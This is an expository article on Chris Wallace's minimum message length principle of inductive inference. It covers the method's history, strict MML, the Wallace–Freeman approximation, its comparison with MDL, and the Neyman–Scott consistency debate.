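# Minimum message length: Chris Wallace's principle of inductive inference

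## The best explanation as the shortest two-part message

Minimum message length (MML) is a principle for choosing between hypotheses given some data. It ranks hypotheses by the length of a two-part message. The first part states the hypothesis, and the second gives the data in the code that would be most efficient if the hypothesis were true. The best explanation is the hypothesis with the shortest total message.

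Wallace and Boulton introduced the idea in *An information measure for classification* (1968) as a way of sorting objects into classes. Chris Wallace (1933–2004) trained as a physicist and became the foundation professor of computer science at Monash University in Australia; David Boulton was his research student. Wallace later extended the idea to statistical inference in general, and its fullest statement is his book *Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length*, published posthumously in 2005. Applications now include clustering, regression, decision trees and Bayesian networks, according to Lloyd Allison's summary *Minimum Message Length (MML)*.

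MML is Bayesian. It requires a prior, the probability an investigator gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis afterwards.

### Probability and code length

A binary code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each event that a sender may have to report. The receiver must be able to tell where one string stops and the next begins, so no string may be the beginning of another. Four events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 could have the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, which use two bits per event. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 reduce the average to 1.75 bits by assigning shorter strings to the more probable events. In this second code, an event of probability p has a string of −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4 and three for 1/8.

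No code can achieve a shorter average length than that rule gives. Once the sender has used the string 0, no other string can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. In general, a string of L bits uses up a fraction 2^−L of the possible strings, and the fractions for all the events cannot add up to more than 1. If an event of probability p gets a fraction q, its string has −log₂ q bits. The average length then exceeds −Σ p log₂ p by Σ p log₂(p/q). This excess is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every event. Claude Shannon established the result in 1948, and Wallace and Boulton built on it.

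The code length −log₂ p is usually not a whole number. A sender who encodes long runs of events together can bring the average length per event as close to it as desired, so MML calculations keep the fractions. Wallace and Boulton used natural logarithms, which measure length in nits; one nit is about 1.44 bits. In either unit, the code lengths of independent events add because their probabilities multiply.

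### Assertion and detail

Before any data arrive, the sender and receiver agree on a set of hypotheses and a prior h over them. The sender then looks at the data x, picks a hypothesis θ and transmits two things. The assertion names θ and takes −log₂ h(θ) bits. The detail encodes x on the assumption that θ is true and takes −log₂ f(x|θ) bits, where f(x|θ) is the probability that θ gives to the data. The total is

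−log₂ h(θ) − log₂ f(x|θ).

Suppose ten tosses of a coin give nine heads, and the sender must report the exact sequence. The agreed set contains two hypotheses: a fair coin, with prior 0.9, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with prior 0.1. Each toss takes one bit to encode under the fair coin, while under the biased coin each head takes 0.152 bits and the single tail takes 3.32 bits.

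| Hypothesis | Assertion (bits) | Detail (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, prior 0.9 | 0.15 | 10.00 | 10.15 |
| Biased coin, prior 0.1 | 3.32 | 4.69 | 8.01 |

The biased coin takes over three bits to assert, but it saves more than five in the detail and wins by 2.14 bits.

*A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and Georgeff, 1983) applies a stricter test, counting a message as an explanation only if it is shorter than the data in their original form. Ten tosses take ten bits to record without a theory. The message takes 8.01 bits with the biased coin and 10.15 with the fair coin, so only the first counts as an explanation. This is reasonable, since calling a coin fair means that its tosses have no pattern to exploit.

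Wallace and Georgeff applied the same test to points scattered in a square, some lying along straight lines and some just noise. One set of points took 317.7 bits to list. A theory with one line reduced this to 294.9 bits, but a theory with two lines took 298.7, because describing the second line added more bits than it saved. For another set, the best one-line theory took 320.8 bits, longer than the list, and a two-line theory took 309.0. They also reexamined Brian Gaines's attempt to recover the rules behind short strings of letters by fitting machines with different numbers of internal states. Adding states never made the fit worse, and Gaines had no formal way to decide where to stop. In one example, the detail alone was shortest with seven states, but the whole message was shortest with four. Gaines had also favoured four by eye, though this agreement is only modest evidence, and in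 another of his examples the shortest message came from a two-state machine, while he had preferred six states.

### The link with Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior of θ as h(θ) f(x|θ) / r(x), where r(x) is the overall probability of the data, summed over all the hypotheses. The length of the two-part message is therefore

−log₂ (posterior of θ) − log₂ r(x).

The second term is the same for every hypothesis. So when the hypotheses form a discrete set, the one with the highest posterior probability always has the shortest message, and the difference between two message lengths is the logarithm of the posterior odds. In the coin example, the odds are 2^2.14, or about 4.4, to 1 for the biased coin, which gives it a posterior probability of 0.82. Wallace admitted in his 2005 book that if MML did no more than this, it would be no real advance on Bayesian inference.

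The correspondence also works in reverse. Any code for stating theories implies a prior of 2^−L for a theory whose name takes L bits. Wallace and Georgeff openly accepted that choosing a language for theories means choosing both which theories are available and how probable each one is beforehand. This choice can decide which theory wins. If the coin had given eight heads, the fair hypothesis would have won, taking 10.15 bits to the biased one's 11.18. With equal priors and the same eight heads, the biased hypothesis would have won, taking 8.86 bits to the fair one's 11.

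This limits how far MML can support Occam's razor, the maxim that the simpler of two adequate theories is preferable, which Allison says MML realises in practice. The fair coin had a short assertion only because its prior was 0.9. If the two priors were exchanged, the biased coin would have the short assertion, although neither coin would be any simpler. To that extent, a short assertion reflects what the investigator already found plausible, and this gives someone who doubts that simple theories are more probable no reason to change their mind.

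Part of the razor holds even when the prior changes. Wallace and Boulton foresaw the objection that a prior's form is unknowable, and replied that the important terms in their formula came from how finely a parameter must be specified and hardly at all from the shape of the prior. Suppose an investigator is almost certain in advance that a population contains thirty classes. Stating the number thirty then adds almost nothing to the message's length, but the message must still describe thirty classes, and each description singles out one possibility among many. Only a prior concentrated on the right descriptions before the data came in could remove that extra length. A theory with many adjustable parts therefore needs a long assertion under any prior that is spread out over their possible values, and this seems to be the sounder sense in which MML favours simplicity.

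### Parameters on a continuous scale

Most statistical hypotheses contain real numbers, and the formula above does not work for them. Let the coin's chance of heads, θ, be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured. The prior is now a density, which gives a probability to any interval of values but zero probability to any exact value, so an assertion that stated an exact value would be infinitely long.

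A Bayesian might choose the value at which the posterior density is highest. For nine heads in ten tosses, the density is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.9. If we instead describe the coin by the logarithm of its odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), the density is multiplied by θ(1 − θ). It becomes proportional to θ¹⁰(1 − θ)², which peaks at θ = 0.83. The answer therefore depends on the choice of scale, even though the data and prior beliefs are the same.

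Allison (2011), in *On MML*, resolves this difficulty by noting that people measure and state everything with finite precision. An estimate quoted to a few decimal places stands for an interval, which has a nonzero probability and therefore a finite code length. Allison therefore rejects the common view that MML just means choosing the highest posterior. The investigator must also decide which values are distinct enough to name and how wide an interval each should cover. Wallace and Boulton had already met the problem in 1968, when they had to round the averages that described each class.

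### From cosmic rays to the 1987 paper

Wallace (2003), in *A Brief History of MML*, traced his interest to a physics seminar he attended as an undergraduate. An experimental group reported that the intensity of a type of cosmic ray rose and fell with the Earth's orientation to the stars, an effect that chance would produce only one time in a hundred. Wallace noticed that the fit depended on placing the peak within about two hours. The group would have been just as excited by a peak in any of the twelve two-hour positions, which raised the probability of a false alarm to about one in eight. Allowing for other patterns they would also have welcomed, he put it nearer one in five. The effect disappeared over the next year of observations. Wallace concluded that the more precisely one must specify a hypothesis to make it fit, the less the fit supports it.

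Boulton arrived in about 1966 to work on electronic circuits. When that project failed, Wallace offered him a problem that a geologist had once raised, which was how to sort sediment samples from oil wells into kinds. Boulton thought of a theory as a concise record of data, with the periodic table as his model, and wanted to compress the measurements. Wallace wanted a Bayesian analysis that took account of how precisely each class had to be described. After weeks of argument, they did the mathematics separately, compared notes, and found that the two methods were equivalent.

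Their program, Snob, ran on the University of Sydney's KDF 9 computer. It searched for the classification that gave the shortest message, where the message stated the number of classes, the label and typical measurements of each class, and then the class and measurements of every object. The detail always gets shorter as classes are added, so maximum likelihood, which chooses whatever makes the observed data most probable, cannot determine the number of classes. The assertion gets longer as classes are added, so the total length has a minimum. The program could therefore settle the number of classes without the arbitrary stopping rules that other methods needed.

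Wallace and Boulton tested their program on about 30 measurements from each of 217 fur seal skulls, which zoologists had assigned to six species. The program had no information about sex or place of capture. It found seven classes, which corresponded fairly well to the males and females of the better-represented species. It failed to separate two species whose average measurements seldom differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and it put seven young males of another species among the females. Wallace reported in 2003 that biologists had since merged those two inseparable species. The trial was promising but small. Wallace and Boulton had not yet run the program on any other data set with an established classification or compared it with rival methods.

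Wallace later formulated strict MML, an exact version of the principle for any well-defined set of hypotheses, but it was too mathematically complex for almost any practical use. He developed workable approximations but had little success publishing them. One referee for a leading statistical journal found it "objectionable" that adding obscure terms could improve on maximum likelihood, but did not call the method wrong. Wallace did not yet know that Ray Solomonoff had published a related theory of prediction in 1964. Jorma Rissanen independently reached a similar principle in the 1970s.

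A study of stone circles won the statisticians over. The engineer Alexander Thom had argued that the prehistoric builders of Britain's stone circles used a standard unit of length and exact shapes based on right-angled triangles with whole-number sides. Conventional statistical tests of his theory had been inconclusive. John Patrick, who had surveyed a number of Irish circles, came to Wallace as a doctoral student and encoded the survey data twice, once under Thom's theory and once assuming that the circles were roughly round and smooth. Wallace and Georgeff reported that the second, simpler theory gave the shorter message, with some evidence that the builders liked bilateral symmetry. Twenty years later, Wallace remembered the analysis as supporting at least one of Thom's shapes and none of the rest, but the earlier report was written closer to the time of the work. Patrick and Wallace published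 the analysis in 1982, in a chapter that David Dowe's *Christopher S. Wallace publications* lists as *Stone Circle Geometries*.

One reader was Peter Freeman, professor of statistics at the University of Leicester, who had analysed Thom's data without reaching a firm answer. He spent a sabbatical year with Wallace to find out whether the method was sound. Their joint paper, *Estimation and inference by compact coding*, appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1987, nearly twenty years after the seal skull work. It gave statisticians a usable approximation to strict MML, including a formula for how precisely to state a real-valued parameter.

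## How precisely an estimate should be stated

Quoting an estimate to more decimal places lengthens the assertion but shortens the detail, because the stated value fits the data better. The best precision minimises the total length of the message.

Wallace (1996), in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, found this precision for a single measurement x whose error follows a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, when the prior is flat over a wide range. The sender and receiver agree on a list of permitted estimates at intervals of s, and the sender states the one nearest to x. Each estimate stands for a cell of width s. The prior probability of a cell is proportional to its width, so the assertion's length contains the term −ln s. Moving the estimate a distance δ away from x adds δ²/(2σ²) nits to the detail. The average of δ² over a cell is s²/12, so the part of the message length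 that depends on s is

−ln s + s²/(24σ²) nits.

The average message is shortest when the spacing s satisfies s² = 12σ², or s ≈ 3.46σ. The average squared rounding error, s²/12, then equals σ², so rounding shifts the estimate about as much as chance shifts the measurement. A spacing of σ would make the average message 1.13 bits longer, and a spacing of 10σ would make it 3.76 bits longer.

Even the best spacing is so coarse that rounding adds an error of variance σ² to a measurement that already has an error of variance σ², which doubles the mean squared error. Someone who only wanted to be close to the true value would do better to report x itself.

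### Strict MML

Evenly spaced estimates suit a flat prior and a constant σ, but most problems have neither. Strict MML, which Wallace and Boulton published in 1975, is a general rule for deciding which estimates belong on the list. The sender and receiver must agree on the list before the data arrive, so the rule has to take account of every data set that might occur. It divides all the possible data sets into cells and gives each cell a single estimate. The expected length of the message is then

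I = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ − Σⱼ Σₓ r(x) log f(x|θⱼ),

where the inner sum runs over the data sets x in cell j. As before, r(x) is the overall probability of x, averaged over the prior. The estimate for cell j is θⱼ, and qⱼ is the probability that the data will fall in that cell, which is the sum of r(x) over its members. The first term is the average length of the assertion, and the remaining term is the average length of the detail. Strict MML chooses the cells and estimates that make I as small as possible.

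A large cell has a short assertion because the sender will use it often, but it also contains data sets that its single estimate fits badly. The prior affects the code only through r(x).

### Ten tosses of a coin

In *Introduction to Minimum Message Length Inference*, Makalic and Schmidt (2022) worked through an example in which a coin is tossed ten times and its chance of heads has a uniform prior. The data are the number of heads. Under this prior, all eleven possible counts are equally probable, so r(x) is 1/11 for each. The best estimate for a cell is the average proportion of heads among its counts.

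| Cells | Average assertion (bits) | Average detail (bits) | Average total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven counts together | 0 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Each count separate | 3.46 | 1.46 | 4.92 |
| {0}, {1–4}, {5–9}, {10} | 1.68 | 1.97 | 3.65 |

With a single cell, the estimate is always 0.5 and the sender need not state it, but the detail is long. With eleven cells, the estimate is always the observed proportion, and stating it takes more than twice as many bits as the detail. (Makalic and Schmidt print 9.84 bits for the total message length in this case, about double what their formula gives.) The optimal partition has four cells, with estimates of 0, 0.25, 0.70 and 1. Counts of zero and ten get their own cells because estimates of exactly 0 and 1 make them certain, so the detail needs no bits.

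The sender could also encode just the count, with no estimate. That takes log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, so stating an estimate adds 0.19 bits on average. Any two-part code here has some extra length of this kind, because it reserves some of its strings for combinations that the sender will never use, such as three heads encoded with the estimate 0.70. The goal in MML is therefore the shortest encoding that also states an estimate, rather than the shortest possible encoding of the data.

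The mirror-image partition, {0}, {1–5}, {6–9}, {10}, is equally short, and its estimates are 0, 0.30, 0.75 and 1. Makalic and Schmidt follow Wallace in treating such ties as unimportant in practice, since either code is efficient. This is hard to accept if the estimate itself matters, because five heads in ten tosses gives an estimate of 0.70 under one code and 0.30 under the other, and neither code allows the obvious answer, 0.5.

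The list gets finer as the data accumulate. One toss justifies a single cell, with the estimate 0.5. Thirty tosses justify six cells, and the two in the middle each cover nine counts, or a range of about 0.3 in θ.

Wallace defended strict MML by how hard its estimates are to distinguish from the true value, rather than by how close they are to it. Suppose two sealed boxes receive the same data and each returns an estimate. One box is an oracle that always returns the true value. An examiner who knows the prior sees the data and both estimates, and must decide which estimate is better by a rule that treats the boxes alike. Wallace called the other box a false oracle if no such rule would, on average, prefer the oracle to it. A box that returns a random draw from the posterior passes this test, because the draw has the same distribution as the true value given the data. Wallace argued that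 strict MML also comes close to passing when the sender encodes a long series of unrelated problems in one message.

On this basis, the online summary *Strict MML (SMML)* describes these estimators as, "in an important sense, as good as it is possible to be". That sense is limited because it assumes that the true values are distributed according to the prior, and because an estimator can pass the test while being less accurate than its rivals. Wallace noted that a random draw from the posterior has about twice the variance of a conventional Bayesian estimate when the prior varies slowly. Joint messages also behave oddly. For two unrelated measurements, hexagonal cells are slightly more efficient than square ones, but they allow a change in one measurement to alter the estimate for the other.

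### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

There are 678,570 ways to divide eleven counts into cells, and the number grows faster than exponentially as counts are added. The coin problem is still manageable because its counts have a natural order and the best cells contain only neighbouring counts. If the gaps before, between and after the counts are treated as twelve points on a line, each of the 66 possible cells is a link from one point to a later one. The length of a link is the amount its cell adds to the expected message length, so the best partition is the shortest route from the first point to the last. Graham Farr and Wallace used this structure in an algorithm for one-dimensional discrete data that runs in time polynomial in the sample size.

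Most problems have no such order. A die, for example, gives several counts where a coin gives one, and nothing indicates in advance which combinations of counts belong together. Whether a data set should join a cell depends on what else is in the cell, so a program cannot settle the cells one at a time. Farr and Wallace showed in 2002 that strict MML is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems thought to have none. Makalic and Schmidt explain this by noting that strict MML is a case of set partitioning, which is itself NP-hard. That alone doesn't prove the result, because an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one, as the coin shows.

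Dowty (2018), in *SMML estimators for 1-dimensional continuous data*, extended the solvable cases to a class of continuous distributions with one parameter, which includes the normal distribution with known variance. A data value on the boundary between two neighbouring cells must take the same number of bits to encode with either cell's estimate. This gives one equation for each boundary, and a computer can solve them together by Newton's method. For a normal measurement with σ = 1 and a normal prior of standard deviation 2, the middle cell runs from −1.92 to 1.92. Its width of 3.84 is close to the 3.46 that Wallace found for a flat prior.

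A solution to these equations may not be the best one. Dowty found one set of six boundaries that no small adjustment could improve, although another set gave a message shorter by less than a millionth of a nit. A difference this small seems to matter more in theory than in practice.

### The Wallace–Freeman formula

Wallace and Freeman's 1987 approximation, MML87, avoids the search for cells. It applies the reasoning about a rounded measurement to any smooth model, using only the observed data.

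Suppose that the sender states a value θ which stands for a cell of width w. If the prior density h is roughly constant across the cell, the cell's prior probability is h(θ)w, and the assertion takes −log h(θ) − log w. The effect on the detail depends on the Fisher information F(θ), which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameter changes. Rounding the parameter by δ adds about ½F(θ)δ² nits to the detail, or F(θ)w²/24 on average over the cell. The sum −log w + F(θ)w²/24 is smallest when

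w = √(12/F(θ)).

Substituting this width gives a total message length of

−log h(θ) + ½ log F(θ) − log f(x|θ) + ½(1 − log 12).

The Wallace–Freeman estimate is the value of θ that minimises this length. With several parameters, F is a matrix, its determinant |F| replaces F(θ) in the formula, and the constant is different. For the normal measurement, F is 1/σ² and the width is again 3.46σ.

Fisher information is proportional to the number of independent observations, n, so a hundred times as much data justifies stating a parameter ten times as finely. Each parameter therefore adds about ½ log n to the message length in large samples. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, applies the same penalty per parameter.

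Unlike the peak of the posterior density, the Wallace–Freeman estimate does not depend on the choice of scale. Stretching the scale by some factor divides both h and √F by that factor, and the formula uses only their ratio. In the earlier example of nine heads in ten tosses, the prior density on the scale of θ is 1 and F is 10/(θ(1 − θ)), so h/√F is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)). On the scale of log odds, the prior density is θ(1 − θ) and F is 10θ(1 − θ), which gives the same ratio. Either way, the estimate is the value of θ that maximizes θ^9.5 (1 − θ)^1.5, which is 0.864. Strict MML does not depend on the scale either, because its cells group data sets, not parameter values.

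For y heads in n tosses, the uniform prior gives the estimate (y + ½)/(n + 1). Five heads in ten now gives 0.5, and ten heads gives 0.955, so the estimate no longer rules out tails. For three heads in ten, the estimate is 0.32 and the message length is 3.61 bits, compared with 0.25 and 3.46 bits for the strict code above.

Makalic and Schmidt found that the average length under the formula is within 0.1 bits of the strict minimum whenever there are at least five tosses. This is closer than the derivation would suggest, because the derivation assumes that cells are small, and at θ = 0.5 the cell for ten tosses is 0.55 wide, more than half the entire range. The formula only approximates a message length, so its average for ten tosses, 3.59 bits, can be slightly below 3.65 bits, the lowest average any real two-part code can achieve.

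### How far the estimates differ from maximum likelihood

Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, showed that the formula amounts to maximum likelihood with a small penalty. Dividing the message length by n and dropping the constants leaves

−(1/n) log f(x|θ) + (1/n) [−log h(θ) + ½ log |F₁(θ)|],

where F₁ is the Fisher information from one observation. Maximum likelihood minimises the first term alone. The penalty in square brackets does not grow with the data, and its weight of 1/n shrinks, so the two estimates converge.

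Their proof requires independent observations from one of the distributions in the model. The true parameter value must be the only best-fitting one and must not be at the edge of its range. The likelihood and penalty must be smooth near that value, and the Fisher information matrix must be invertible. Other technical conditions ensure that a minimum exists and that sample averages converge. Under these conditions, the Wallace–Freeman estimate converges to the true value, and in large samples its errors have the same distribution as those of maximum likelihood. The theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, so it does not apply when that number grows with the data.

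The theorem gives the difference between the two estimates, which is proportional to 1/n. For the coin with a uniform prior, the difference is about (½ − θ)/n, which moves the estimate slightly towards one half. If the prior density is proportional to √|F₁| (the Jeffreys prior), the penalty is constant and the Wallace–Freeman estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate.

Makalic and Schmidt illustrated the theorem with the Weibull distribution, a common model of how long things last before they fail. Its shape parameter k determines whether the risk of failure rises or falls with age. On average, maximum likelihood overestimates k by about 1.38k/n, where n is the number of observations, or about 7% of k when n is 20. They simulated 100,000 samples of 20 observations for each of 20 values of k between 0.1 and 10, with the scale parameter fixed at 1. The Wallace–Freeman estimate, computed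 with half-Cauchy priors, which decline slowly as a parameter increases, had a much smaller average error than maximum likelihood over most of this range.

The improvement depends heavily on k. According to their formula, the Wallace–Freeman estimate removes about 87% of the leading bias at k = 10, 44% at k = 1 and only 1% at k = 0.1. The determinant of the Fisher information does not depend on k in this model, so the downward correction comes from the half-Cauchy prior on k. The example is therefore better evidence for the value of a sensible prior than for anything specific to message length.

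Their 2022 paper compared estimates of the correlation between two normally distributed quantities, using a uniform prior on the correlation. With 20 pairs of observations, MML had a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood whenever the true correlation was below 0.64 in absolute value. With 50 pairs, the threshold was 0.6. For correlations near 1, the two methods were almost indistinguishable.

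This pattern arises because the MML estimate is always closer to zero than the sample correlation, though the adjustment almost disappears for strong correlations. With 20 pairs, a sample correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.26, while 0.9 becomes 0.87. Pulling estimates towards zero helps when the true value is fairly close to zero, so the advantage for weak correlations is real but unsurprising. Makalic and Schmidt saw a similar effect when they estimated the difference between two group means, in units of the standard deviation. With five or ten observations per group, maximum likelihood tended to overestimate the difference and MML to underestimate it. In larger samples, the estimates were indistinguishable.

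They also used message lengths to test whether two quantities were correlated, choosing whichever hypothesis gave the shorter message. With 30 pairs and no true correlation, MML wrongly reported a correlation in 3.7% of simulations, compared with 5.3% for a standard test devised by Ronald Fisher. When the true correlation was 0.5, MML detected it in 79.1% of simulations and Fisher's test in 82.0%.

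## MML compared with minimum description length and maximum likelihood

The penalty of about ½ log n per parameter also appears in minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist at IBM, introduced in 1978. Both MML and MDL are ways of judging a statistical model by how far it can compress the data. Wallace named two differences in his 2005 book. MML requires a prior, while MDL is meant to work without one. MML is also used to select a single hypothesis with all its parameter values, while MDL is used to select a class of hypotheses. Given points on a graph, someone using MDL might choose quadratic curves over straight lines, while someone using MML would choose one particular quadratic and state its coefficients to a suitable precision.

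Supporters of MML often point out that it predates MDL. Dowe's *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness* (2010) lists MML publications from 1968 to 1975, all earlier than Rissanen's publications on MDL. Makalic and Schmidt describe MDL as an independent development from around the same time. The publication dates are not in doubt, but they have no bearing on which method works better.

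### The normalised maximum likelihood code

Suppose that a sender could look at the data x, find the best-fitting parameter value θ̂(x), and encode x with it without telling the receiver what it was. The length would be −log f(x|θ̂(x)). No real code can achieve this for every data set, because the probabilities f(x|θ̂(x)) add up to more than 1. A popular form of MDL, the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, divides each of them by their total, C. The length becomes

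−log f(x|θ̂(x)) + log C, where C = Σ f(y|θ̂(y)) over all possible data sets y.

For the number of heads in ten tosses, C is 4.66 and log₂ C is 2.22 bits. Encoding three heads takes 1.91 bits at the best-fitting probability of 0.3, so the total is 4.13 bits. The term log C, known as the parametric complexity, is roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses that one could distinguish using the data. Here that number is between four and five, and the strict MML code for the same problem uses four estimates.

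The justification for NML is that it minimizes the largest excess over the unattainable ideal length. Its excess is log C for all data sets. Any code that is shorter than NML for some data sets must be longer for others, so its largest excess is greater. For example, a code that gives all eleven counts the same length takes 3.46 bits for each. Ten heads would ideally take no bits, so the excess is 3.46 bits, compared with 2.22 for NML.

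This protection makes the average message longer if the uniform prior is right. NML then averages 3.68 bits, compared with 3.46 for the equal-length code and 3.65 for strict MML, which also states an estimate. Someone who distrusts the prior has no reason to care about that average and may reasonably prefer NML's guarantee.

### How close the two lengths are

In large samples, the NML length for a model with p parameters is approximately

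−log f(x|θ̂) + (p/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫√|F₁(θ)| dθ,

where F₁ is again the Fisher information from one observation. The integral also appears in the Jeffreys prior, which is √|F₁| divided by that integral. Substituting this prior into the Wallace–Freeman formula gives

−log f(x|θ̂) + (p/2) log n + log ∫√|F₁(θ)| dθ + (p/2)(1 + log κₚ).

The constant κₚ measures the rounding error when the cells have the best shape in p dimensions, and κ₁ is 1/12. Most terms are the same in both formulas, and the MML length is greater by

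(p/2) log(2πe κₚ).

This difference is 0.18 nits for one parameter, 0.31 for two and 0.44 for three. For a large number of parameters p, it is about ½ log(πp) − 0.58, which is only 2.3 nits for a hundred parameters. By comparison, ½ log n is 3.5 nits for each parameter with a thousand observations. In small samples, the approximations behind the formulas also matter. For three heads in ten tosses, the Wallace–Freeman length with a Jeffreys prior is 4.15 bits, only 0.02 more than the exact NML length.

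The two methods therefore usually rank models alike if the MML user adopts the Jeffreys prior, but they can disagree substantially with a different prior. Three heads take 3.61 bits to encode under the Wallace–Freeman formula with a uniform prior, about half a bit less than under NML.

### Wallace's objections to MDL

Wallace objected that C is infinite for many ordinary models. One example is a single measurement x from a normal distribution with known standard deviation and unknown mean. The best-fitting mean is x, so every possible x has the same density at its best fit, and the total over an unlimited range is infinite. Limiting the range makes C finite, but a wider range gives a longer code. Choosing a range has much the same effect as using a flat prior over it.

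Rissanen originally advocated NML without weighting the parameters. According to Makalic and Schmidt, he and his colleagues later proposed several modified codes to deal with infinite complexity, including some that use a luckiness function v(θ). The codes with a luckiness function replace the best fit with the largest value of f(x|θ)v(θ), both for the observed data and in the total C. A luckiness function favours some parameter values, as a prior does, but its user need not believe that those values are more probable. The worst-case guarantee still holds, relative to the weighted fit.

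This answers the technical objection but removes much of the original contrast between MDL and MML. If the luckiness function v is h/√|F|, the value that maximises f(x|θ)v(θ) is the Wallace–Freeman estimate. A constant v gives maximum likelihood, which is also the Wallace–Freeman estimate under the Jeffreys prior. An MDL user who accepts luckiness functions can therefore reproduce any Wallace–Freeman estimate, and the remaining disagreement is about what the weighting means.

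Wallace also complained that NML guards against unobserved data. Every possible data set contributes its best-fit probability to C, even if the parameter value that fits it is very implausible. Rissanen rejected the assumption behind this complaint, arguing that data need not come from any of the distributions in a model, in which case an average over a prior may not describe anything real. Strict MML also depends on unobserved data, but it weights each data set by r(x), so implausible data have little influence. Wallace's complaint is convincing only to someone who trusts the prior used to compute those weights.

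His remaining objection was that the classes are arbitrary. The line y = 2x belongs to the class of straight lines and also to the class of quadratics, with a zero coefficient for x², so its NML code length depends on which class the investigator puts it in. An investigator comparing many classes must also encode the choice of class, and the lengths of those codes imply a prior over classes. Still, selecting a class works well when scientists want to know whether a relationship is straight or curved and have little interest in the exact coefficients, which is often the case.

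### The Neyman–Scott problem

Wallace and Dowe made the stronger claim that MML is consistent in problems where maximum likelihood is not. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as data accumulate. Their main example was a problem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948.

Suppose a laboratory weighs N objects J times each on the same balance. Object i has an unknown weight μᵢ, and every weighing has a normal error with the same unknown variance σ². The laboratory wants to estimate σ². It keeps adding objects while J stays fixed, so the number of unknown weights grows with the data.

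Let mᵢ be the average of the J readings for object i, and let s² be the average squared distance between each reading and its object's mᵢ. Maximum likelihood estimates σ² as s². With two readings a and b, each is |a − b|/2 from their mean, so each contributes (a − b)²/4. The expected value of (a − b)² is 2σ², so as the number of objects grows, the estimate converges on σ²/2 rather than σ². With J readings per object, it converges on (J − 1)σ²/J, because each mean lies closer to its own readings than the true weight does.

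The Wallace–Freeman calculation starts from the negative log-likelihood, which, apart from constants, is

NJ log σ + [NJs² + J Σ(mᵢ − μᵢ)²]/(2σ²).

The Fisher information is J/σ² for each weight and 2NJ/σ² for σ. Its determinant is proportional to σ^−(2N+2), so ½ log |F| contributes −(N + 1) log σ to the message length. Wallace and Dowe used a prior proportional to 1/σ and flat in every weight, which contributes + log σ. The best estimate of each weight is mᵢ, and the part of the length that depends on σ is

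N(J − 1) log σ + NJs²/(2σ²).

This is smallest when σ² = Js²/(J − 1), which is consistent. With two readings per object, it doubles the maximum likelihood estimate.

The correction comes from the precision to which the weights are stated. With a larger σ, each weight can be stated more coarsely, which saves log σ nits per object. The total saving grows in proportion to N, as does the bias of maximum likelihood, and exactly cancels that bias.

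Other methods can also estimate the variance correctly. Dowe and Wallace acknowledged in 1997 that maximum likelihood is also consistent if one first averages over the unknown weights. Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, blamed the failure of maximum likelihood on an ill-defined model and showed that a simple recasting makes the method consistent and asymptotically efficient. For pairs of readings, an investigator can apply maximum likelihood to the differences a − b, which do not depend on the weights and have variance 2σ², and get the right answer without a prior. The advantage of MML is that it estimates every weight as well as estimating the variance correctly.

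### Changing the prior

Brand (2016), in *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott*, showed that this success depends on the prior. He let the density of each weight also scale as 1/σ, so the full prior is proportional to 1/σ^(N+1). The prior now contributes +(N + 1) log σ to the message length, which cancels the −(N + 1) log σ from the Fisher information. Only the likelihood remains, so the estimate is s², the same as maximum likelihood. The message can still state each weight more coarsely when σ is larger, but the lower prior density cancels the saving.

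Brand called this the scale-free prior, and Dowe pointed out to him that it is the Jeffreys prior for the problem. Therefore, whenever maximum likelihood is inconsistent and a Jeffreys prior exists, the Wallace–Freeman estimate is inconsistent under that prior. MML writers had often stated their Neyman–Scott result without mentioning the prior, and Brand's example refutes that unqualified version.

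Brand wrote that his prior is "in no way pathological". He argued that one can get the same problem from Wallace's prior by changing the model, so that object i has a mean reading of μᵢσ instead of μᵢ. But the ordinary Bayesian posterior fails here as well. After averaging over the weights, the posterior density of σ is proportional to

σ^−(NJ+1) exp(−NJs²/(2σ²)),

which concentrates around σ² = s² as N grows. With two readings per object, any Bayesian who used this prior would become almost certain that the variance was half its true value. Brand's change of model leaves that posterior as it was.

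The trouble seems to come from spreading the weights over an infinite range. If each weight had a flat prior between −100σ and 100σ, its density would still scale as 1/σ, but a large weight would rule out small values of σ. Many weights drawn from that prior would show how large σ had to be. With an infinite range, no weight rules out any value of σ, but the N factors of 1/σ still favour small values. Brand's example is therefore stronger evidence against the Jeffreys prior in problems with many parameters than against encoding the data in two parts.

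Wallace's own result also depends on a flat prior for the weights. Suppose that each object has two readings and that the investigator's prior is the true distribution of the weights, which is normal with a known standard deviation of 2σ. The usual Wallace–Freeman formula then overestimates σ² by about 14%, however many objects there are. The prior pulls each estimated weight away from its mean reading, and the extra distance inflates the estimate of measurement error. Adding the curvature of the log prior to the Fisher information restores the correct limit. The error for each weight is small, but it does not average out when every object adds a new parameter.

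### Strict MML and the claim of general consistency

Brand's paper also covers strict MML, which no one had previously worked out for a natural problem with many parameters. Under the scale-free prior, shifting and rescaling an optimal code produces another optimal code, so the same data can have a continuum of strict MML estimates, depending on which code the sender and receiver have agreed on. Brand proved that the maximum likelihood estimate is always among them, and concluded that strict MML is inconsistent.

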